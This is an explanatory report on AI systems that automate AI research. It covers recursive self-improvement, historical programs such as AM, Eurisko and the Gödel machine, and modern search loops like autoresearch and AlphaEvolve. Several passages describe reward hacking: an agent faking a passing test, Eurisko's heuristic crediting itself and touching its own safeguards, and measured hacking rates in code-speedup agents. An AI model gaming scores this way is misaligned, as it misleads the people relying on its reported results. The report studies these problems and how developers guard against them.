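# AI systems that automate AI research, and the track records of the people building them

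## What does it mean for AI to automate AI research?

Automating AI research means using AI systems to make better AI systems. This work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), includes the ideas, code, data, experiments and analysis behind a new model, and the decisions about what to pursue. People did all of it for most of the field's history. Since about 2023 they have handed a growing share to AI, first by copying snippets of code from chatbots and later by letting AI systems write and run programs for hours. Much of this happens inside the companies that train the strongest models (the "leading labs"), chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an "automated AI researcher".

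According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Others see it as just people using better tools in projects that people still run.

### How an AI model gets made

Most of these models are large language models, programs that predict text. Each starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the network goes through an enormous collection of text and code piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Engineers track progress by validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on. If the model gave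 probability *p* to the correct piece, the error on that piece is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

Post-training makes this text predictor useful. Engineers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The lab then tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one common benchmark, SWE-bench, which gives the model a real codebase and a real bug report and accepts a fix if it passes the project's own tests.

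All of this uses compute, the computing power used to train and run models and carry out experiments. A full training run is expensive, so researchers usually try ideas on small models first and use the few that work in the main run. OpenAI describes much of its research as this kind of labour-intensive effort to get one more improvement into a core model, and says a failure at any step can hold up all the others.

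A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that takes many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. The ordinary software that lets it do this is called the scaffold (some sources say "harness"). It includes the prompts, the tools, the memory, and any procedure for searching among alternatives. The same model can do much better or worse with a different scaffold.

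Reward hacking is a familiar problem with agents that work towards a score. It means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An agent told to make a failing test pass might repair the program, or it might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why a sensible measure offers only limited protection. A score may track the real goal well under ordinary conditions, but searching hard for high scores can turn up cases where a high score no longer means the goal has been met. Automated research is vulnerable to this because an agent can try a great many variants against the same measure, and a person may look only at the one that scores highest.

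### Six phases of the work

"AI research" is too broad a category for anyone to say how much of it AI does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, proposes a finer division into more than sixty tasks under six phases. It is modelled on O\*NET, the US database that economists use to break about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but a task like writing experiment code would then have appeared under every stage.

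To illustrate the phases, suppose a team suspects that its training text contains too many near-identical web pages and that removing them would lower validation loss.

| Phase | What it covers | A task in the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to start, continue or fund | Judge whether the idea deserves scarce compute |
| Design | Research ideas and technical plans | Specify how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates |
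| Build | Code and datasets | Write the filter and produce the cleaned text |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch two small training runs and restart one after a chip fails |
| Analyse | Making sense of results | Check whether the lower loss comes from the filter or from chance |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Write a memo that recommends the filter for the main model |

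Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists and a person mostly leads the work. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and accepts that the list could mislead if future systems make progress in ways unlike today's; for example, AI systems may not need to write each other memos.

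Even rough ratings show that some research tasks are more automated than others. Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and search, rated 11 kinds of task on a similar scale of five levels. They put running experiments and deployment engineering at level 4, and designing model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2. Only one of the 99 individual ratings reached level 5, at which the AI also picks the research objectives. These are nine people's opinions of their own project, but they fit reports from other developers. Anthropic, which runs a much larger operation, reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

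### Three claims that people run together

The mildest claim is that AI helps researchers, which few people in the field would now dispute. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025.

Saying that AI carries out whole research projects is a bigger claim, because the AI must then propose an idea, code it, run it, check the result and choose the next idea itself. In April 2026 Anthropic published a case that comes close. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week, and the agents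 closed 97%. The agents used 800 hours of cumulative working time and roughly $18,000 of compute, so the efforts were far from equal. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The third claim is that AI improves itself recursively. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is improvement in which the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursion. A system can get better repeatedly without getting better at making improvements. The survey finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not yet show reliably accelerating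 self-improvement.

One of Anthropic's own tests shows that AI can help a great deal with AI research and still be far from recursive self-improvement. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

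This is clearly help with AI research, but the faster code still trains the same small model, which is no better at speeding up code than before. Mythos Preview has not changed either. For the process to become recursive, the lab would have to make a comparable saving on its full-size training runs and use the freed compute to train a stronger model. That model would have to be better at finding the next saving, and there would have to be savings left worth finding. Any of these steps could fail. A 52-fold gain in one activity also doesn't speed up everything around it. If training runs take up five weeks of a ten-week project, running them 52 times faster means the project still takes just over five weeks.

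Each new Claude did better than the last, and recursion may explain some of the rise from 3 to 52. But the test does not measure how much of the improvement between models came from Claude's own work and how much came from people and additional compute.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw similar lines, although their middle claim is that better AI reinforces its own assistance to research, and they warn that evidence of assistance does not establish the stronger claims. They add that recursion could run through a whole organisation of people, agents and automated tests, not just through one program rewriting its own code, provided that each round's gains raise the capacity for the next. So a lab could in principle have some recursion while people still direct every project, or have agents that complete whole projects without any recursion. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system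 that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says of that, "We are not there yet".

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway self-improvement in machines is much older than language models. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described it in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The central passage appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would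 never need to make another invention after the first such machine.

Good's argument is weakest in the step from "can design a better machine" to "explosion". By definition, the machine designs better machines than people can, but the definition doesn't specify how much better each successor is, how long it takes to build or how much compute it needs. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, the process could become very slow. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that a feedback structure does not by itself determine a growth law. Good also started from a machine that already beats people at everything, so his argument barely covers today's systems, which are far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others.

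### Has it already happened?

Definitions differ in how much the AI must be able to do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers, defines AI systems for AI R&D automation as those "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", frontier models being the most capable of their day. The term comes from Eth, whose definition is far stricter and requires that the systems be able to substitute for any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. Field and colleagues chose the looser wording to avoid steering the people they were interviewing.

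AI already meets the broad definition of automating AI research, because a system that writes most of a leading lab's code contributes meaningfully to that lab's next model.

By the strict definition it is not, and the best evidence again comes from Anthropic, which has rated its AI R&D work on Epoch AI's scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the results for August 2026. AI did at least large chunks of the task (level 3 or higher) in more than 90% of the work. It led the task in 26%, up from under 1% in February, and was fully autonomous in none of the work the company measured. That is very fast progress for six months, but it still falls short of a system that could replace any remote worker. The strict test is demanding because a system fails it if there is even one kind of remote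 job it cannot do.

Companies also set goals that fall between making a meaningful contribution to research and replacing the whole research staff. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

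The strict definition treats the workforce as a whole, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that company-wide shares can conceal a single line of research in which AI already leads every task. AI could run the whole research loop in one part of a lab long before it could replace all of the lab's researchers. Anthropic also disputes that choosing the direction, the piece still missing, matters as much as it seems to. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI research could accelerate a good deal with people still choosing the problems. But if the rare ideas and the choice of problems limit the pace of research, automating everything else will speed it up less than the shares suggest.

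### Why look at the builders as well

Tests of today's systems cannot settle that disagreement, because it concerns abilities the systems do not yet reliably have. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies building them, which publish it voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own measures, as Pistillo and colleagues complain. Anyone deciding how seriously to take a date like March 2028 is partly judging the people who set it, and can at least check how their earlier claims turned out. As long as people choose the problems and allocate the compute, the pace of progress also depends partly on how well the builders make those choices.

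Track records need careful interpretation because a past success may owe as much to timing, money or colleagues as to judgement. Good had a distinguished career and made an argument that researchers still discuss sixty years later. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to the organism.earth collection, but no one did.

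## What became of earlier attempts to build AI that designs AI?

Good argued that machines could design better machines, but he did not say how to build the first one. About a decade later, Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, made one of the earliest working attempts.

### AM and Eurisko

Lenat finished a program called AM, for Automated Mathematician, in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try. One heuristic was to find examples of any new concept, and another was to generalise a concept that had too few. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on whichever had the highest rating, and added the interesting results to its stock of concepts. Each concept was a short program in the language Lisp, so AM could make a new concept by changing a few symbols in an old one. For example, replacing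 "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives the definition of a list of lists.

Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that his program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also found the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that AM began to run out of good concepts after about 200 discoveries. The share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and it started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

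Lenat thought the trouble was that heuristics written for sets were little use in number theory. Adding new heuristics by hand helped only slightly. His next program, Eurisko, therefore treated each heuristic as a concept like any other, so heuristics could work on heuristics. Each one had a "worth" of up to 1,000, which rose or fell with its results.

Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* gives an example of how his program, Eurisko, revised its own heuristics. One rule suggested generalising any operation that had often succeeded. A heuristic called H12 qualified, so Eurisko changed the "and" joining its conditions to an "or". The new version looked relevant in many more situations but was useful in no more of them. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake, including one that ruled out changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Two of these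 became permanent after a trial period. This was recursive self-improvement on a tiny scale, since the program had become slightly better at writing heuristics.

It also led to an early case of reward hacking. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not see why. It turned out to be adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he eventually put a small core of the program beyond their reach.

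Eurisko became famous for winning the national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Entrants spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated some 10,000 battles and drew design rules from the results. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each, while Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships and sank 5, leaving it with 81 ships against 15. Lenat told Johnson that after the second win the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

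Lenat was frank about the limits of Eurisko's wins. Much of what it found was loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat also read the results about every 12 hours, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Another entrant came second in 1981 with a similar but less extreme fleet, which suggests that a person could come close to Eurisko's result without the program.

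Eurisko was less successful in other areas. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it examined another thousand concepts. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko also modified its own code, for instance by replacing a general equality test with a faster, stricter one. Most of these changes were useless or caused bugs, but a few were improvements.

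### What others made of Lenat's programs

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as their example of a wider problem in AI research. They argued that its techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, and that other researchers could build little on programs like it. Lenat attributed AM's success to its heuristics, but he had published them in loose English, so nobody could check that claim. Lenat conceded part of the criticism. In practice AM had closer to 150 rules than 243, and some of them were very large.

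Haase (1987) went further in *Discovery Systems* by partly rebuilding both programs at MIT. He traced AM's leap from sets to numbers to one heuristic, which worked only once. It took lists of the same length and replaced every item with the same symbol, so any list of three items became "T T T". Lenat saw the result and named it "Numbers", so he supplied the meaning himself. The heuristic could do nothing with its own output, because it recognised only a few fixed kinds of pattern and "T T T" contained none of them. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can build on the concepts it produces.

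Lenat's own explanation is more useful for judging later systems. Many mathematical ideas can be written in a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often gives another sensible idea, which he came to see as close to a fluke. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, small changes mostly produced nonsense. Changing heuristics worked even less well from the start, because some ran to more than a page of code. Eurisko did better after Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

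But this did not last either, because the rules for writing rules eventually stopped producing useful new ones. Lenat decided that his programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) recalled that he started it "knowing we had little chance of success". He hoped that Cyc would reach a critical mass of knowledge by the mid-1990s and then learn mostly by itself. It grew to about 30 million statements over four decades but never reached that point.

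Researchers could not properly test why Eurisko had worked, because Lenat never released its code. White_Flame (2023) describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how enthusiasts found both programs in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death, and how one of them got Eurisko running again. Long before, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich had called AM successful in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain it.

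### The Gödel machine

Eurisko tried changes and kept those that seemed to work. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. The program, described in his paper *Gödel Machines*, could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites.

The program starts with a set of axioms, which are formal statements it takes as given. They describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches systematically through possible proofs. Before making a rewrite, it must prove that

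*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching)

where *u* is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that the change beats waiting as well as beating the current code, and on this basis Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal. The guarantee covers only the reward as the axioms define it. If cheating would raise that reward, a proof that cheating pays would count too.

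No one has built a Gödel machine that improves itself on practical tasks. An engineer who wants to change how fast a neural network learns usually tries the change and checks the validation loss. A Gödel machine would have to deduce the effect on all its future rewards from a formal description of the network and of everything it might encounter. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine would therefore have to pass over some useful rewrites. In 2011 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber did groundwork for an implementation by working out what kind of programming language it would need.

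*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a logical problem for AI that designs AI. It considers an agent that acts only on proofs and hands over to a successor that does the same. To approve the successor, the agent should be able to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove this in general about its own proofs. The simplest agents of this kind could therefore approve only successors that reasoned in a weaker system than their own, which makes indefinite self-improvement difficult.

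The name survives in the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which drops the proof and tests each change instead.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky came to this problem after planning to build such a system himself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins. His *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) proposed a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. It would not need human-level ability at the start. Programmers would make most of the improvements at first, and the AI would take over more of the work as it got better. The institute also began developing Flare, a programming language meant to make programs easier for other programs to read and change. The institute expected its final system to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

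The institute completed neither the language nor the AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised against donating to it, partly because it did little that could show outsiders whether its ideas worked.

The institute stopped building partly for lack of progress and partly because Yudkowsky changed his mind about the risk. He had at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out good goals for itself. In the early 2000s he decided that this was wrong, and that a self-improving AI with badly specified goals would probably be a catastrophe. The institute turned from building a seed AI to the theory of how to make one safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody got far enough to test a seed AI, so the plan is weak evidence about whether such a system can work, and better evidence that confidently predicted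 dates can be far off.

### Neural architecture search

Automated design came back in the 2010s with much more modest aims. Machine learning had a goal that a program could measure, accuracy on test data, and designing neural networks was tedious. Researchers called the automation of such work AutoML.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published the best-known method in 2016, in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. A small network called the controller writes a description of a new network, layer by layer. Ordinary software builds that network, trains it and measures its accuracy *R* on images held back from training. The controller's adjustable numbers then change in proportion to

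(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*(design)

Here *P* is the probability the controller gave to that design, ∇ log *P* is the direction of change that would make the design more likely, and *b* is a running average of recent accuracies. The update makes a design more likely if its accuracy is above this average and less likely if it is below.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, using 800 graphics processors for about four weeks. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best design of a similar kind, a small gain for so much compute. The search was also not recursive, because it produced image classifiers, which could not do the controller's job of designing networks.

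Other researchers soon cut the search time to under a day on one processor, mainly by letting candidate networks share trained weights. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar then tested how much the search methods contributed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), they picked designs at random from the same sets of options that the published methods used. With weight sharing, random search reached an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, a leading method, and did slightly better than DARTS on a language benchmark. Random search could come this close because people had already filled these sets with good components, much as Lenat had benefited from Lisp. Li and Talwalkar also found that published papers often lacked the material needed to reproduce their results exactly.

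Google researchers tried to remove that human contribution in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang, So and Le, 2020). They started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, made random changes, and kept copying the programs that scored best. The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. But it worked on tiny problems, and even there good algorithms could be as rare as one in a trillion candidates. Lenat had reported that Eurisko found an interesting chip component about once in 500 plausible candidates, and thought that one in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s. By 2020 Google could search at very long odds because each test took very little computation, but nobody can run that many tests when each one means training a large model.

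Some of this work lasted. Automatic tuning of settings such as the learning rate is now routine, and Google combined architecture search with human design to make the MobileNetV3 networks that run on phones. Its AlphaChip system applied reinforcement learning to the layout of Google's chips. A search in 2017 picked out Swish, a function that other researchers had already proposed, and many large language models use a variant of it. But people designed the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models.

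### What language models have changed

The biggest change is that newer systems make better guesses about how to alter a program. Eurisko and AutoML-Zero had little information about what the code was for, so most of their changes were wasted. A language model has learned from a large amount of human code and can usually propose a change that at least makes sense. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model that drafts, improves, debugs and combines machine learning programs. Its developers trained it on the results of running such programs, much as Eurisko's heuristics were meant to improve with experience. On a set of machine learning competitions, this training raised the average rate of medal-level results from 39.39% to 60.61%, with the same search procedure and a limit of 12 hours per task.

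Language models have also largely solved the problem that led Lenat to Cyc. They learn a great deal of everyday and technical knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as rules. Because they can write almost any program, they depend less on a menu or a notation that suits the task, though people still usually choose the task and how it is scored.

They have done less to reduce the cost of testing ideas. Better guesses mean fewer wasted experiments, but someone still has to run the rest, and a training run for a leading model costs vastly more than a Traveller battle. They also have not removed the weakness that Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic exploited, and the proofs Schmidhuber wanted are still infeasible for systems of this size.

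It is also unclear whether language models will run out of discoveries as AM did. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that growth in finite systems typically slows along an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows where that slowdown would begin for AI research done by AI. AM's slowdown began after about 200 discoveries, and Lenat understood the reason only years later.

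## How does an automated research system work?

Today's automated research systems work in much the same way as Eurisko. They propose changes, test them and keep what works, but a language model now proposes the changes. This research loop is easiest to follow in a system small enough to describe in full.

### Autoresearch, the simplest version

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch in March 2026. It lets an AI coding agent improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch* that only three files matter. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the model and its training code, all of which the agent may change. The third is a page of instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises.

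Every training run lasts five minutes, so the agent gets through about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. charleslow's notes on *karpathy/autoresearch* summarise the instructions, which amount to this:

```
best_code  = the original training code
best_score = train_and_score(best_code)         # 5 minutes

repeat until a person stops the program:
    new_code  = the agent's edit of best_code
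    new_score = train_and_score(new_code)       # 5 minutes
    if the run crashed:
        try a few repairs, then give up on the idea
    else if new_score < best_score:             # lower is better
        best_code, best_score = new_code, new_score
    else:
        throw new_code away
```

The score is validation loss in bits per byte. This is the model's total error on the test text, calculated with log₂ instead of ln, divided by the length of the text in bytes. Because the score is per byte, the agent can't improve it just by cutting the text into smaller, easier pieces.

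Karpathy left a version of this running for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3%. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

### The loop step by step

A person starts the loop by giving the agent a goal, some working code and a way of scoring results. The agent then tries to raise the score, and the usual failure is that the score leaves out something people care about. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that five-minute runs could favour changes that help early in training but hold the model back later. The score can also take a long time to get right. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needs the same kind of input, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*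 (2026) describes experts spending many months working out the constraints and scores that would steer it to valid solutions.

Next the agent reads the instructions, the current code and the earlier results, and proposes an idea. Its ideas are often narrow. Karpathy conceded on Hacker News that, without more specific instructions, his agent seemed to default to tuning settings such as the learning rate. When he told it to look for ideas in a related project, it also tried new pieces of model design. Some of them worked, and the time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Elie Bakouch of the company Prime Intellect set agents to work on optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's numbers in response to its errors. The agents beat the best human record, but Bakouch said in *the era of (auto) research* (2026) that they had combined and refined published methods and had not found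 a new optimizer.

The agent then turns its idea into code. In some systems it writes a complete program, and in others it writes a list of edits, each giving the exact lines to remove and their replacements. A crash is easy to spot. Code that runs but doesn't do what the agent intended is worse, because a bad score then counts against an idea the code never tested.

Running the code takes most of the time and money. Autoresearch runs one program at a time on one processor, so it needs no scheduling. In the larger system behind *Frontis-MA1*, a central scheduler sends each program to a free machine, which runs it in an isolated workspace and returns a score, logs and any error messages. The system distinguishes six outcomes, including a crash, a timeout and a run that finished without producing an answer. This is useful because an idea that times out may only need a faster implementation.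 Adding machines brings results sooner, but the system can't use the result of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time. Another Hacker News commenter worked out that an agent with 16 processors had matched the result of a single processor in an eighth of the time, so it used twice as much computing.

The system must then decide whether a better score reflects a real improvement, reward hacking, or luck. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, measured reward hacking on tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors. The rate was 55% for a basic agent and 39% for one that engineers had refined over two years. Developers commonly guard against reward hacking by showing the agent one score while it works, then grading its final answer on data it has never seen. Hidden data also helps with luck, but only if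 there is enough of it.

Finally, the system chooses what to build on. Autoresearch always continues from its best version so far, a strategy called greedy search. This is simple and needs little computation, but it can get stuck. If two changes each do harm alone but help together, autoresearch will normally discard the first before trying it with the second.

### How luck can look like progress

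Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, even with identical code. Karpathy trained a model seven times with one version of nanochat, his project that autoresearch builds on, and scored each trained model on CORE, a combination of 22 tests on which higher is better. The scores, reported in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with an average of 0.257 and a standard deviation of about 0.005. Four runs reached the target of 0.2565, which is GPT-2's score, and three missed it.

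Now suppose that an agent tries 100 changes, once each, and that all of them are useless. If the scores follow a normal distribution with this average and spread, the highest of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

0.257 + 2.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.27

After Karpathy added the changes that autoresearch had found, the average over five runs was 0.269, a real improvement. But the best of 100 useless changes would look just as good.

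The log of a keep-or-discard loop would be even more misleading. The loop keeps a change only if it beats every score so far, including the first score of the original code. When nothing has any effect, the second run has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of changes kept is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

So the log would typically contain about four "discoveries", each better than the last, and none of them would do anything.

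The researcher can correct this by running the winner ten more times and ignoring the lucky score that got it chosen. The new average will be close to 0.257, with a standard error of 0.005/√10, or about 0.0016. A real gain of 0.012 would be more than seven times the standard error and hard to miss, although a fair comparison also requires repeat runs of the original code. Running all 100 changes four times each would take 300 extra runs instead of ten and be less effective. It would halve the noise, but the best useless change would still appear to gain about 0.006.

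Real searches contain some useful changes among the useless ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true effects of the changes, and *e* the standard deviation of the noise that affects each one separately. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the other candidates that is real is

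*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If all changes are useless, *s* is 0 and none of the lead is real. If the true effects vary as much as the noise, half of the lead is real.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. When the loop reused the same 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 new questions removed the average error, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. This testing took about a tenth of the resources used by the search.

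Stricter rules for accepting changes did not produce better final instructions. On one task, requiring changes to pass a standard statistical test lost most of the available gain, because the test rejected real improvements along with lucky ones. Fresh tests are therefore more dependable for measuring a loop's gains than for increasing them.

Autoresearch is less exposed to luck than the CORE example suggests, because it selects changes by bits per byte, which nanochat's notes describe as less noisy. Its 20 changes, applied together, also improved a model twice as deep as the one the agent had experimented on. That is good evidence that the combined improvement was real, though some of the 20 changes may have contributed nothing.

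### Three more elaborate designs

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, searches a tree of programs. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves a population of programs. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, also chooses the research question and writes up the results.

| System | What it changes | What it builds on next | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | One file of training code | The best version so far | Improved training code |
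| AIDE | A program for a set task | A program anywhere in the tree, in the basic version the best one | One finished program |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a codebase | A mix of strong and varied earlier programs | The best-scoring program |
| The AI Scientist | The question, the code and the text | The best programs from each stage of the research | A paper |

AIDE produces a new program by drafting one from a new idea, debugging one that crashed, or improving one that works. It keeps every program in a tree, attached to the one it came from, so the agent can return to an old branch when a newer one stalls. After each run, AIDE makes a second call to a language model to extract the score and any useful feedback from the output. Srikanth and colleagues give their version a fixed dollar budget for each task, which covers both generating the model's text and running the code, so an agent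 can't look better just by spending more.

The basic version of AIDE is still greedy, because it always works on the highest-scoring program. Other systems deliberately use some of their attempts on lower-scoring programs. The system behind *Frontis-MA1* also takes into account how fast a branch has been improving and how unusual it is. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* compares greedy, tree-based and evolutionary search on machine learning competitions. It finds that good results depend on how well the search method suits the available ways of changing a program. Weco has since used AIDE to rewrite its own scaffold.

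AlphaEvolve is the design with the most practical results. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any candidate. The system then picks a parent program and several others as inspiration from its database, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes changes to the parent, the scoring function tests the new program, and the system stores the result in the database. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ideas.

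The database keeps different kinds of good program, and groups of programs develop partly separately, so one early success doesn't take over the search as it can in a simpler loop. Candidates can also go through a series of tests that need increasing amounts of computing, and drop out at the first one they fail. This leaves more computing for the promising ones. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from its language model and could test only programs that ran in under 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of proposals, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate.

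AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. The scoring code rounded the numbers in each candidate to whole or half values so that the final method would be exact, and anyone can check it by doing the algebra. In Hu and Tang's formula, *e* is zero here, so AlphaEvolve could try any number of candidates without the risk that a wrong one would score well by luck. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

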